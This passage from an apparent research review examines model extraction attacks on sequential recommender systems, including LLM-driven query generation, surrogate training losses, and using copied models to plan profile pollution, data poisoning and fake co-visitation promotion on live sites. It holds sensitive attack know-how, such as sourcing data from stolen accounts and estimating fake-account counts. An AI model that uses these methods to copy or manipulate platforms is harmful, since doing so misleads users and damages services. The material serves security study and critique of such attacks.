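Zhang and Liu conclude that even a little real data is valuable. But the benefit may come mostly from mixing random picks with picks from the list, which an attacker could do without real data. On Beauty, the model that predicts which listed item a person will pick scored only 0.53 to 0.56. Guessing appears to score 0.5 on this measure, so the model had learned very little from the real histories. Testing an attack that chose at random between the two kinds of pick would show which explanation is right, but the baselines don't include one.

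Zhang and Liu's query budget counts only the invented histories the attacker submits, but step 1 also needs lists for the real histories. With 10% of the data, that adds roughly 100,000 lists on MovieLens and more than 300,000 on Steam, where the invented histories need about 250,000. With 1% of the data, it adds a tenth as many, which makes the smaller sample the better trade-off.

### Where the data could come from

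Zhao and colleagues object that Zhang and Liu's attack needs real histories, which limits where it applies. Zhang and Liu do not settle how the attacker gets these histories, but they mention social engineering and unauthorised access to a database. Zhu and colleagues suggest public datasets and stolen accounts as sources, and a competitor's own records for the auxiliary data.

Public data is the easiest to get. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of promoting products with fake accounts, points to large datasets from Amazon and Steam and to the ratings Netflix released for a competition. But such data goes out of date as the catalogue changes, and a review is only a rough substitute for a click or a purchase. The people in it are also usually anonymous, so an attacker can't look up what the target recommends to them today. Public data can therefore supply the histories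 for Zhu and colleagues' attack, but not the recommendation lists. Anonymity matters less against a sequential recommender, because the attacker can replay an old history from a new account.

Stolen accounts provide both a user's history and their current list of recommendations. About 300 accounts would match the MovieLens experiment, but 10% of a service with a million users is 100,000 accounts. Taking over that many would be a serious crime and hard to hide. Experiments on such small datasets can't show whether the attack needs 10% of users or only a few hundred people however large the service is. A rival could instead pay people who use both services to hand over their histories and lists, which would be slower but much less risky.

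Breaking into the company's database is a possible but strange starting point for these attacks, because an intruder would probably take more than a tenth of the records. With most of the records, the intruder could train a good recommender without copying the company's model.

A competitor's own records are the most plausible source of data, since the company already has them. Tencent Video and iQIYI had more than 5,500 films in common in Xi and colleagues' data. Yet in both studies the attacker also needs some of the target's data, which a competitor wouldn't normally have. Against a sequential recommender, the competitor may not need any. It could take its own customers' histories, remove the items that the target doesn't offer, and submit the rest as queries. It would then train the copy on the target's responses to real sequences of choices, made by the kind of people the competitor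 serves. Neither study tested this.

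## Better queries and better use of ranked lists, 2025 and 2026

An attacker who has no customers of their own still has to invent click histories. In the 2021 attack, the attacker built these histories by picking items at random from the target's recommendations, then trained the copy to rank the listed items in the same order. Several teams have since looked for better histories, and others have tried to improve how the copy learns from each list.

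### Products that the recommender never shows

Autoregressive querying reaches only the items the target recommends. Suppose a shop sells six products, A to F, and its recommender returns two at a time. After A it returns B and C, after B it returns A and C, and after any other product it returns A and B. An attacker who starts from D moves to A or B and then keeps moving among A, B and C. D, E and F can enter a history only as its random first click.

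Zhao and colleagues call this problem exposure bias, because the invented histories contain too many of the items the recommender often shows and too few of the others. The bias is worst in a large catalogue. With 5,000 histories on the Beauty dataset, the random first clicks cover at most 9% of the 54,542 products.

Random histories avoid this problem, which is probably why, in Zhao and colleagues' tests on Beauty, they produced closer copies than autoregressive histories did. But random histories hardly resemble real customers' behaviour.

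### A language model that plays the customer

LLM4MEA, the attack that Zhao and colleagues proposed, uses a language model to choose the clicks. The aim is to imitate a person with a steady taste instead of someone who picks at random. The language model reads the items' titles, which any visitor can see. In the main experiments it was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The attack builds each history as follows:

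1. Get the target's 100 recommendations for the history so far, and shuffle them.
2. Shorten the history by keeping only its beginning and end. With room for four films, a history that runs from A to H becomes A, B, G, H.
3. Once the history reaches a set length, ask the language model to summarise the imaginary customer's taste, and include that summary in later prompts.
4. Give the language model the summary, the shortened history and the shuffled list, and ask what the customer would pick.
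5. Add the chosen item or items to the history and start again from step 1.

The shuffling corrects for the language model's tendency to choose items near the top of a list. When the researchers gave it 100 unrelated products in random order, it made 70% of its choices from the first 30 places.

Since the language model still chooses from the target's recommendations, these steps don't remove exposure bias. Zhao and colleagues therefore add histories made of items drawn at random from the whole catalogue. They use enough draws to cover 90% of the catalogue on average. For n items, that takes

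n × (1/(0.1n + 1) + 1/(0.1n + 2) + … + 1/n) ≈ 2.3n draws

The number is larger than n because more and more draws repeat earlier items. Beauty needs about 126,000 draws. If the histories were 50 clicks long, as in 2021, 5,000 of them would contain 250,000 clicks, and random draws would make up half the data. On Steam, which has a smaller catalogue, the share would be about 12%.

### How much the language model adds

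The researchers tested the attack on the Beauty, Steam and Games datasets. Games is a set of Amazon reviews covering 23,464 video game products. Each attack used 5,000 histories, and each copy had the same architecture as its target. The table gives Agreement@10. For comparison, the last column shows copies trained on a limited sample of the target's real data.

| Dataset and model | Random histories | 2021 attack | Language model only | Language model and random histories | Real histories |
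|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, NARM | 0.626 | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.639 | 0.605 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.641 | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.753 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.701 | 0.244 | 0.286 | 0.674 | 0.705 |
| Games, NARM | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| Games, SASRec | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
| Games, BERT4Rec | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.635 |
| Steam, NARM | 0.690 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
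| Steam, SASRec | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.584 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.565 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.714 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the full attack improved agreement by an average of 37.7% over the 2021 attack and 11.0% over random histories. Most of the 37.7% comes from two results on Beauty, where agreement doubled for NARM and nearly tripled for BERT4Rec. The median improvement over the 2021 attack was 11%.

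Most of the improvement seems to come from the random histories. Replacing random picks with the language model's choices raised average agreement from 0.565 to 0.595, below the 0.627 from random histories alone. Using the language model's histories and random histories together raised agreement to 0.697. On Steam, the language model alone did about as well as the 2021 attack for two of the three targets.

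The gains from Zhang and Liu's attack may have come from the same kind of mixing. Neither study tested the 2021 attack with some random histories added. If that combination also averaged about 0.69, the attacker would not need a language model.

A comparison of the invented histories with the real data supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the two differed in how often each item appears and in how often each pair of items appears in succession. Compared with the 2021 attack, their method reduced the first difference by 65% on average but the second by only 5%. Random draws can correct the item frequencies. The language model was mainly meant to make the order of clicks more realistic, which improved only slightly.

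Plain random histories gave higher agreement than the full attack for BERT4Rec on Beauty and on Games. The researchers attribute the Beauty result to sparse data with weak sequential patterns. On Games, adding random histories to the language model's histories lowered agreement from 0.532 to 0.512, so exposure bias doesn't explain the result there. Which method does better also depends on how much of the list one compares. The copy trained on random histories matched the target's top-ranked game 38% of the time, compared with 51% for the copy trained only on the language model's histories.

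A rival who only wants good recommendations still gains little from the extra effort. Copies trained on random histories had a higher Recall@10 than those from the full attack in seven of the nine cases. Their average was 0.594, compared with 0.579 for the full attack. The test ranked each person's next item against 100 random ones.

Making invented histories more realistic may also bring little further gain, at least with 5,000 of them, since even real histories gave an average agreement of only 0.714. For NARM, the full attack beat real histories on all three datasets, perhaps because a sample of real histories also leaves out many rare products.

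In the attack on NARM on Beauty, the language model used 102 million tokens, cost only $7.69, and finished in under two hours. That price is for picking five items from each list, and picking one at a time costs about $38. Neither figure covers getting the lists from the target, which would probably be harder on a live site.

An attacker could also run a free language model. Zhao and colleagues tried three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same target and got agreement of 0.603, 0.618 and 0.634. Random histories, the simplest alternative, had given 0.626 without any language model, so two of the three models made the attack slightly worse.

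### Searching for histories that the copy gets wrong

Sim4Rec, the attack by Wang and colleagues, builds histories from the target's lists, as in 2021, but deals with overexposed items by giving less weight to those it has already used. An item that has appeared f times in the invented data gets a weight of 1/(f + 1), though a different formula applies from the third appearance on. The attack then halves the weight of any item already in the current history.

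Suppose a list contains three games. The attacker has never used the first, has used the second once in another history, and has used the third twice, including once in this history. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/6, so the attacker picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In the 2021 attack, each game would have a one-in-three chance of being picked.

The attack next trains a small recurrent network, the generator, to produce similar histories. It then improves the generator and the copy in turn:

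1. The generator produces a batch of histories, and the attacker gets the target's list for each.
2. The copy trains on these lists, along with some earlier ones so that it doesn't forget them.
3. The generator receives a reward for histories on which the copy and the target disagree, and learns to produce more of them.

The aim is to avoid using queries on histories that the copy already handles well. The generator can't learn by following a gradient back through its choices, because clicks are discrete, with nothing halfway between two games. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator according to the rewards its histories receive.

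Wang and colleagues tested the attack with a budget of 1,000. Each entry below shows Agreement@10 for the 2021 attack followed by Sim4Rec:

| Target | Copy | MovieLens | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | NARM | 0.689, 0.710 | 0.611, 0.642 | 0.364, 0.398 |
| NARM | SASRec | 0.549, 0.585 | 0.512, 0.561 | 0.334, 0.369 |
| SASRec | SASRec | 0.502, 0.723 | 0.502, 0.645 | 0.125, 0.242 |
| SASRec | NARM | 0.354, 0.644 | 0.187, 0.579 | 0.075, 0.192 |

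The average rose from 0.400 to 0.524, but almost all the gain came from SASRec targets. For NARM targets, no improvement exceeded 0.05. Sim4Rec also reduced the penalty for guessing the wrong architecture. For a SASRec target on Steam, a NARM copy scored 0.315 lower than a SASRec copy under the 2021 attack and 0.066 lower under Sim4Rec.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Removing the step that trains the generator on penalised histories reduced average agreement the most, by 0.147. Removing the search for difficult histories reduced it by 0.065, and removing the penalty on frequent items reduced it by 0.066. So coverage and a sensible starting point seem to matter at least as much as the search.

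The budget of 1,000 is hard to interpret. If it means 1,000 histories, it conflicts with another of the paper's settings, under which 12,800 histories (100 batches of 128) are stored for training the copy. The attack also needs the target's lists both to build the initial histories and to train the generator.

Random histories usually did worst in these experiments, unlike in Zhao and colleagues'. For SASRec on Steam, their agreement was 0.206, compared with 0.720 in the later study. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a thousand histories of 50 random clicks would still cover each game almost four times on average. The teams probably trained their targets or copies differently.

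*BECOME* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also tries to use its query budget better. Its attack periodically checks the target's responses and reallocates the remaining queries. When choosing the next click, it limits how often an item can appear but still considers the item's rank on the target's list.

### A copy that learns from a graph

Changing the surrogate's architecture can also produce a better copy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, compared surrogate designs and found that graph convolution worked best. This design treats people and items as points in a network and links each person to the items they chose. It updates each point's vector by combining the vectors of its neighbours. If a person watched two films with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a simple average gives that person (0.5, 0.5).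 The films' vectors then change to reflect their viewers, and repeating the process carries information between people who have no film in common.

Their attack, DBGRME, trains such a copy on interactions invented by a generator. The copy's design is meant to reduce overfitting, which here means learning quirks of the invented data that don't carry over to real users. Against LightGCN, a recommender that itself uses graph convolution, DBGRME did 17.4% better than PTQ, the version of Zhu and colleagues' attack that uses some of the target's real histories and its lists.

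Notably, an attack with no real data outperformed one that had some, but there are two reasons for caution. PTQ left out the rival's data, so it was not Zhu and colleagues' strongest attack. The graph-based copy also had the same basic design as LightGCN, and in most experiments on sequential recommenders, matching the target's architecture made the copy closer.

### Learning from the whole list

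Once the attacker has a list, the training loss determines what the copy learns from it. The 2021 ordering term compares each item only with the next one, while Sim4Rec's loss compares each item with every item below it. Sim4Rec does this by treating the list as a series of choices. The copy's scores give the probability of choosing the first item out of all the candidates, then the second out of those that remain, and so on. Training raises the product of these probabilities.

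For example, the target returns A, B, C, and D represents the unlisted items. If the copy's scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the three probabilities are

- A first: e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.61
- B next: e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.58
- C next: e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.50

Their product is 0.18, and the loss is the negative of its logarithm, 1.74. Raising C's score above D's would reduce the loss. Unlike in 2021, the attacker doesn't have to choose margins. Wang and colleagues did not test this loss separately, so its share of Sim4Rec's improvement is unknown.

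*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* keeps the 2021 loss and adds a second one based on rank. It gives the item in place j a value that shrinks by a constant factor α from one place to the next, then converts the values into weights that add up to 1:

- value: v(j) = α^(j−1)
- weight: p(j) = e^(v(j)/τ) / Σ e^(v(t)/τ), summed over all places t on the list

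The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. The copy's scores for the listed items go through a similar conversion to give its own weights, q(j). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, then measures how far apart the two sets are, and is zero when they match:

KL = Σ p(j) × ln(p(j) / q(j))

The total loss is λ × (2021 loss) + (1 − λ) × KL, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses.

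The researchers set α to 0.97 and τ to 0.5. For a list of three items, the values are 1, 0.97 and 0.941. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 7.39, 6.96 and 6.57, and dividing each by their total gives the weights in the middle column:

| Place | Weight with α = 0.97 | Weight with α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.189 |

With α at 0.97, the weights are nearly equal, so the KL term alone can favor a copy that ranks the items wrongly. Suppose one copy gives the three items weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the correct order, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which puts the target's first item last. The KL is 0.206 for the first copy and only 0.080 for the second, because the second copy's weights are closer to equal. The 2021 loss is therefore needed to keep the items in order.

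The weights differ more on a list of 100, where the first item has 6.7 times the weight of the last and the top ten places have 26% of the total instead of 10%. With α at 0.7, the values fall so fast that the weights are almost identical from about the tenth place on, so the KL term gives the copy hardly any information about the order of the other 90 items.

This may be why the gentler decay worked better. For NARM on MovieLens, agreement rose steadily as α increased from 0.7 to 0.97, where it reached 0.757. That is about 10% higher than at 0.7, which implies a result of roughly 0.69 there, worse than the 0.747 reported for the 2021 loss alone. The paper justifies the weights by saying that people pay most attention to the top of a list, but the copy is imitating a model's ranking, and at the best setting attention would fade very slowly.

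The attacker also chooses the weights without knowing the target's scores, and uses the same weights for every list. If the target rates two films almost equally for one customer and far apart for another, the formula still uses the same weights for both customers. The method therefore changes how much each part of the ranking counts in training, but doesn't recover the missing scores.

### Gains and baselines

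The table gives Agreement@10 for the rank-weight method and two earlier ones. The middle column is a method that combines the BPR loss with margins, from Zhu, Wu and colleagues' 2023 work on membership inference.

| Dataset and model | 2021 attack | BPR and margins | Rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NARM | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.662 | 0.711 | 0.724 |
| MovieLens, BERT4Rec | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.631 |
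| Steam, NARM | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.702 | 0.767 | 0.782 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.721 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.423 | 0.424 | 0.433 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.342 | 0.345 | 0.362 |

Rank weights gave the highest agreement in all nine cases. Their agreement averaged 0.627, compared with 0.595 for BPR with margins and 0.574 for the 2021 attack. The improvement over the better of the two earlier methods was below 0.02 in six cases and largest for NARM on Beauty, where agreement rose from 0.381 to 0.468.

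Some of these results may not be directly comparable. For NARM and SASRec on both MovieLens and Steam, the 2021 attack's Recall@10 and Agreement@10 match, to three decimals, the figures Yue and colleagues published. The researchers probably took these results from the 2021 paper instead of rerunning the attack. But their SASRec targets had a different Recall@10 from the 2021 targets, so the two methods were apparently copying different models.

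One baseline may also be a misprint. For BERT4Rec on Steam, the table lists an agreement of 0.607 for the 2021 attack, but Yue and colleagues reported 0.667 with the same Recall@10. If 0.667 is correct, rank weights would improve agreement by 0.054 instead of 0.114.

Results from reruns of the same attack can differ by more than most of these gains. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* reran the 2021 attack on MovieLens and reports agreement of 0.424 for SASRec and 0.498 for BERT4Rec, compared with the 0.662 and 0.593 that Yue and colleagues had reported. An improvement of 0.01 is therefore meaningful only if the same team runs both methods on the same target, preferably several times with different random starting values.

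### When the target returns every score

An attacker can learn much more if the target returns its scores as well as its ranking. *BAHSD* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an interface that returns a score for every item in the catalogue. The attack also appears to use real customers' histories as queries, so the attacker starts with far more information than an ordinary visitor has.

The attack queries the target with an early part of each click history, a longer part and the whole history. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, these were the first 40%, the first 80% and all of the clicks. The copy learns to match the target's probabilities and the order of its scores at each stage. Another loss term penalizes sharp changes in the copy's predictions between the two shorter versions. This is meant to handle customers with few clicks, for whom the target's scores are often nearly equal and very noisy.

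Zhou and colleagues measured Recall@10 against 99 random items:

| Dataset and model | Target | Best earlier attack | BAHSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.493 | 0.267 | 0.465 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.525 |
| MovieLens, BERT4Rec | 0.794 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.816 |

The "best earlier attack" column covers the 2021 attack, BPR with margins and rank weights, all designed to work from lists alone. Full scores seem to have helped a lot for BERT4Rec on Beauty, but on MovieLens the new method did slightly worse. The experiments don't separate the benefit of the scores from that of the new loss.

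Zhou and colleagues also report an 81% improvement for SASRec on Beauty customers with short histories. But in their detailed results, that gain is for BERT4Rec, whose Recall@10 for these customers rose from 0.247 with rank weights to 0.448. SASRec's rose from 0.469 to 0.505, or about 8%.

The study doesn't report agreement between the copy's lists and the target's. For SASRec on Beauty, the copy had a higher Recall@10 than its target, which would help a rival who wanted a better recommender. But Recall@10 doesn't show whether the two models produce similar lists, and an attacker needs to know that before using the copy to plan an attack on the original.

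## Live platforms: item promotion and the distance from laboratory tests

A rival may want a copied recommender for its recommendations, while a seller could use one to test ways of promoting a product. The seller can add clicks to a history on the copy, see where the product ranks, and repeat this thousands of times without contacting the platform. They then add the clicks that worked best on the real platform. This works only if both models respond to the added clicks in the same way, so the seller needs a copy that has high agreement with the original.

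### Promoting an item with the help of a copy

Yue and colleagues used their 2021 copies to plan two kinds of attack. Profile pollution adds items to one person's history, which immediately changes that person's recommendations. The attacker needs access to the person's account or browser, which the researchers assumed malware would provide. Data poisoning adds invented users to the training data. It can change everyone's recommendations, but only after the owner retrains the model.

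The pollution attack added ten films to each MovieLens history and two items to each Steam or Beauty history. The poisoning attack added one fake user for every 100 real ones, or 60 on MovieLens, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. The effect was measured with NDCG@10, which gives a promoted item 1/log₂(rank + 1) if it reaches a person's top ten and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29.

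The table shows average scores for two of the three models. Popular items are the 20% with the most interactions, and rare items are the 20% with the fewest.

| Dataset and items | NARM, before | NARM, pollution | NARM, poisoning | SASRec, before | SASRec, pollution | SASRec, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, popular | 0.202 | 0.987 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.981 | 0.351 |
| MovieLens, middle | 0.037 | 0.902 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.876 | 0.067 |
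| MovieLens, rare | 0.005 | 0.701 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| Steam, popular | 0.313 | 0.850 | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.745 | 0.352 |
| Steam, middle | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.585 | 0.021 |
| Steam, rare | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.004 |
| Beauty, popular | 0.261 | 0.650 | 0.425 | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.477 |
| Beauty, middle | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.217 | 0.030 | 0.556 | 0.309 |
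| Beauty, rare | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.557 | 0.235 |

On MovieLens, pollution moved popular films to the top for almost everyone, while poisoning barely affected those films in NARM. The comparison is uneven because the fake users used for poisoning had to promote 25 items at once, while pollution could tailor its additions to one person and one item. Rare games on Steam were the hardest to promote. With pollution, they reached only 0.017 in NARM and stayed at 0.000 in BERT4Rec, although SASRec was easier to manipulate.

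Against NARM on the Beauty dataset, poisoning promoted less popular products better than pollution did. The average product there has fewer than seven reviews, so 402 fake customers can easily outnumber the real ones.

The Beauty scores look more impressive than they are, because the researchers again ranked each item against only 100 random ones. A product ranked about 770th in the whole catalogue for every customer, further down than any shopper would scroll, would still score about 0.65, which is what NARM's popular products scored under pollution. The test is stricter on MovieLens because it has far fewer films, and a score of 0.987 there corresponds to roughly second place in the whole catalogue.

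The researchers also planned the same attacks using the original model, to see how much an attacker loses by working from a copy. For pollution, the NARM copy achieved 94.8% of the original's effect on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. Agreement@10 had been almost the same on MovieLens and Steam (0.747 and 0.722), so it doesn't fully predict how useful a copy will be for pollution attacks. For poisoning, the copy and the original gave similar results. Yue and colleagues suggest that the way they built the fake users limited these attacks, in which case a closer copy would not have helped much.

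### Less conspicuous histories and fewer fake users

A platform might notice if someone who watches recent comedies suddenly adds ten unrelated films. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* tries to avoid this by favouring items that real users often choose together with the promoted one. On MovieLens, its attack raised the promoted item's hit rate by about 2.4% over the best earlier attack. Most of the gain seems to come from an improved method of copying the model. For BERT4Rec, that method alone raised the success rate from 0.817 to 0.837, while choosing more plausible items alone raised it to only 0.819.

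The paper also reports that its histories are harder to detect, but it bases this on one MovieLens user and doesn't test a detector. The 2021 attack gave this user 11 extra films, including the promoted film three times and several from the 1930s. The new attack included the promoted film only twice but repeated two others, so its list had eight different titles, compared with nine for the 2021 attack. A simple check for repetition might flag both lists. The new attack also needs records of which items people chose together, which a data-free attacker doesn't have.

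Poisoning has a different practical problem: it can require too many fake accounts. An attack that needs fake accounts equal to 1% of real users would need 10,000 on a service with a million users. Mao and colleagues tested much smaller numbers with an attack that links the promoted item to another item the targeted users were already more likely to want. With fake users equal to 0.1% of the real ones, the promoted book appeared in the top 20 for 1.14% of targeted users in an Amazon dataset. With 0.05%, or 500 accounts per million users, it appeared for 0.38%. The closest comparable method scored zero in both tests.

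These effects are small, though 1% of a large audience could be worth paying for. The attacker also needs part of the platform's data. Mao and colleagues note that they did not test the attack against platform defences such as bot detection and registration limits.

### Fake visits on five live sites

The best-documented manipulation of live recommenders used fake visits rather than a copy of the model. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These lists depend on co-visits, in which one visitor looks at two items in the same session. In a design YouTube had published, the similarity of two videos was their number of co-visits divided by the product of their view counts. This favours little-watched videos, so a new one needs relatively few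 co-visits to appear next to another video.

The researchers chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. For three weeks, they ran a program on one computer that made 2,400 to 3,000 fake co-visits every 12 hours.

| Site | Places in the list | Result of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | Each video appeared beside more than 200 others on average |
| eBay | 5 | Worked, but on a smaller share of attempts than on YouTube |
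| Amazon | 4 | Worked, but some lists disappeared when sales rose |
| Yelp | 3 | Each restaurant appeared beside more than 20 others on average |
| LinkedIn | not given | Each profile appeared in about 15 more lists |

For each video promoted on YouTube, the videos whose recommendation lists changed had more than 600,000 past views in total. The study didn't measure whether anyone clicked on the promoted videos. Demoting a YouTube video took more fake co-visits than promoting one, because the attacker had to push several other videos up to force the target off the list.

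Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate on eBay to the site's hidden view counts, which they had to estimate from purchases and reviews. In a simulation, showing view counts only in bands of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

The experiment changed what real people saw, although the researchers kept it small and reported the attacks to the companies. It tested a relatively simple kind of recommender. By then Google had described a deep-learning system for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues write that they don't know whether fake co-visits would work on it. So while the results are good evidence about five sites in 2017, they are weak evidence about the feeds those companies run now.

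Profile pollution has worked on live sites too. Xing and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could add fake activity to people's histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search by making their browsers send unwanted requests. Yang and colleagues consider that method hard to use on a large scale.

### A copy built from what visitors can see

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) came closer to copying a live recommender. They collected recommendations from Amazon, Airbnb, NetEase Music (a Chinese streaming service) and the MovieLens website, using only pages ordinary visitors can see. On the first three, they opened an item's page, saved its list of similar items, then opened one of those. On MovieLens, they rated films from test accounts and saved the films it recommended. They made at most four requests a minute, and none of the sites blocked them. At four requests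 a minute, loading 50,000 pages takes just under nine days.

The surrogate gives each item a vector of 128 numbers, and training moves items closer together if the site recommends one on the other's page. To recommend items similar to a given book, the surrogate lists the books with the nearest vectors. The table shows how much its lists overlapped with the site's own:

| Source | Items collected | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
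|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 88% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% | – | – |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 73% | 79% | 82% |

These figures are higher than most of the agreement scores from the laboratory attacks, but they come from an easier test. The surrogate probably trained on many of the lists used to test it. In Manhattan, the researchers collected 5,000 listings and tested 5,000, so the test must have covered every listing collected. An attacker who just saved the lists would have scored 100%. A better test would measure how well the surrogate predicts lists that were not in its training data.

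The item pages also reveal much less about a recommender than a personal feed does. A list of products similar to a kettle can be the same for every visitor, so the attacker learns which products Amazon treats as related, but not how it chooses among them for each customer. MovieLens does give personal recommendations, but it is a noncommercial site run by researchers. The copied models may still be useful for promoting a product, since an attacker mainly needs to know which items are similar to it.

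For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues tested item promotion with a copied recommender only on public datasets. On a small MovieLens dataset with a recommender trained by BPR, they added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On average, 29.8% of the promoted films reached a user's top ten. An attacker who knew the algorithm and all the training data achieved 36.5%, so working from a copy reduced the attack's success surprisingly little. When fake users equaled only 0.1% of the real ones, or a single fake user in a dataset of this size, neither attacker got above 2%.

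Another proposal is to attack one category at a time. When 100 fake users targeted the blues section of an Amazon music dataset, 43% of the promoted items reached users' top-ten lists. That section had 6,772 users, so the fake users equalled about 1.5% of its audience.

### Collecting public ratings

Many sites publish their users' reviews, which gives an attacker another source of data. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues simulated a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) on seven public datasets. Each item's page showed who had rated it, and each user's page showed what that person had rated.

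The researchers then compared each chosen user's or item's neighbourhood (the users or items most similar to it) in the crawled data with its neighbourhood in the full dataset. The crawler recovered up to 65% of a neighbourhood on a mid-size dataset and up to 90% on a small one. The researchers conclude that a competitor could learn something useful this way, particularly about a small service.

The crawled data was rarely enough to promote an item. The researchers used it to design fake users, numbering 5% of the real ones, and tested them on a standard neighbourhood-based recommender. Every attack failed on the larger datasets and on BookCrossing, a small set of book ratings that the researchers consider closest to a real service because most users have rated so few of its books. Most attacks succeeded on FilmTrust, which has only about 2,000 films. The fake users typically raised an item's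 predicted rating by about one point, which usually wasn't enough to put it in the top ten.

Standard statistical checks also caught most of the fake users. On MovieLens, they flagged at least 84% of the fake users designed from crawled data, except those based on real people's profiles, where they flagged only 6% to 8%.

These failures show that partial knowledge of a recommender doesn't automatically let an attacker control it. They leave open whether an attack planned on a copied model would work, because Aiolli and colleagues used older attacks that follow fixed rules, such as giving high ratings to popular items, and their crawler collected ratings instead of recommendations.

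### What audits of TikTok can infer

Journalists and researchers also query live feeds to find out how they work. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran automated TikTok accounts with assigned interests and concluded that the time an account spent on each video was the most important signal. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues used viewing histories donated by 347 people to estimate that TikTok chose between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos based on what it had learned about the viewer.

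Knowing that a factor affects recommendations is not enough to copy the recommender. Suppose an audit finds that watching a cooking video to the end brings more cooking videos. Many different models would behave this way, but they could differ in which cooking video they show next, how many they show, and when they switch to something else. A copy has to match the original on all of these choices for each viewer. Audits usually compare averages across groups of accounts, which is enough to identify a signal but not to reproduce an individual feed.

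### How real platforms differ from the laboratory

The 2021 experiments let the attacker submit any history and get back 100 ranked items. On a real platform, a history belongs to an account or a browser session, so 5,000 separate histories could require 5,000 accounts. The attacker may need fewer if the platform's model, like the laboratory models, uses only the latest 50 or 200 clicks, because one account could then start a new history by clicking for long enough. Many shops also make recommendations to visitors who haven't logged in. Submitting many histories is harder on a service that requires a phone number or payment, or that remembers a user's tastes for years.

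Short lists are probably a bigger obstacle. Amazon's four-item list in 2017 gave the order of only three neighbouring pairs, compared with 99 in the laboratory, so the attacker needs many more page loads to learn as much. Feeds may also mix in advertisements and other items that don't come from the recommender. On Yelp, Yang and colleagues found that fake visits couldn't move some restaurants off a list, and suspected that the owners had paid for the position. A surrogate trained on such entries learns the wrong preferences. An endless feed eventually supplies more items, but each one may depend on how the viewer reacted to the one before.

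Large platforms tend to rank in stages. One model picks a few hundred candidates from the catalogue, another puts them in order, and further rules may add variety or remove items. The attacker sees only the final list and can't tell whether a missing item scored badly, never became a candidate or was removed by a rule. Copying can still work, because a surrogate only has to imitate the combined result, and surrogates have copied targets with a different architecture. But ranking in stages probably reduces how closely a single model can match the original.

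An attacker can control signals such as watch time, but producing them makes each query slower. The laboratory histories contained only items in order, but a video platform can also record how long someone watched, what they skipped and what they liked. Yang and colleagues' program played each YouTube video for about three minutes to make the visit more likely to count. At that pace, collecting the million lists used to copy a MovieLens model would take one account almost six years, or 100 accounts about three weeks. The attacker would also need to vary the watch times to learn how they affect the recommendations, which multiplies the number of queries.

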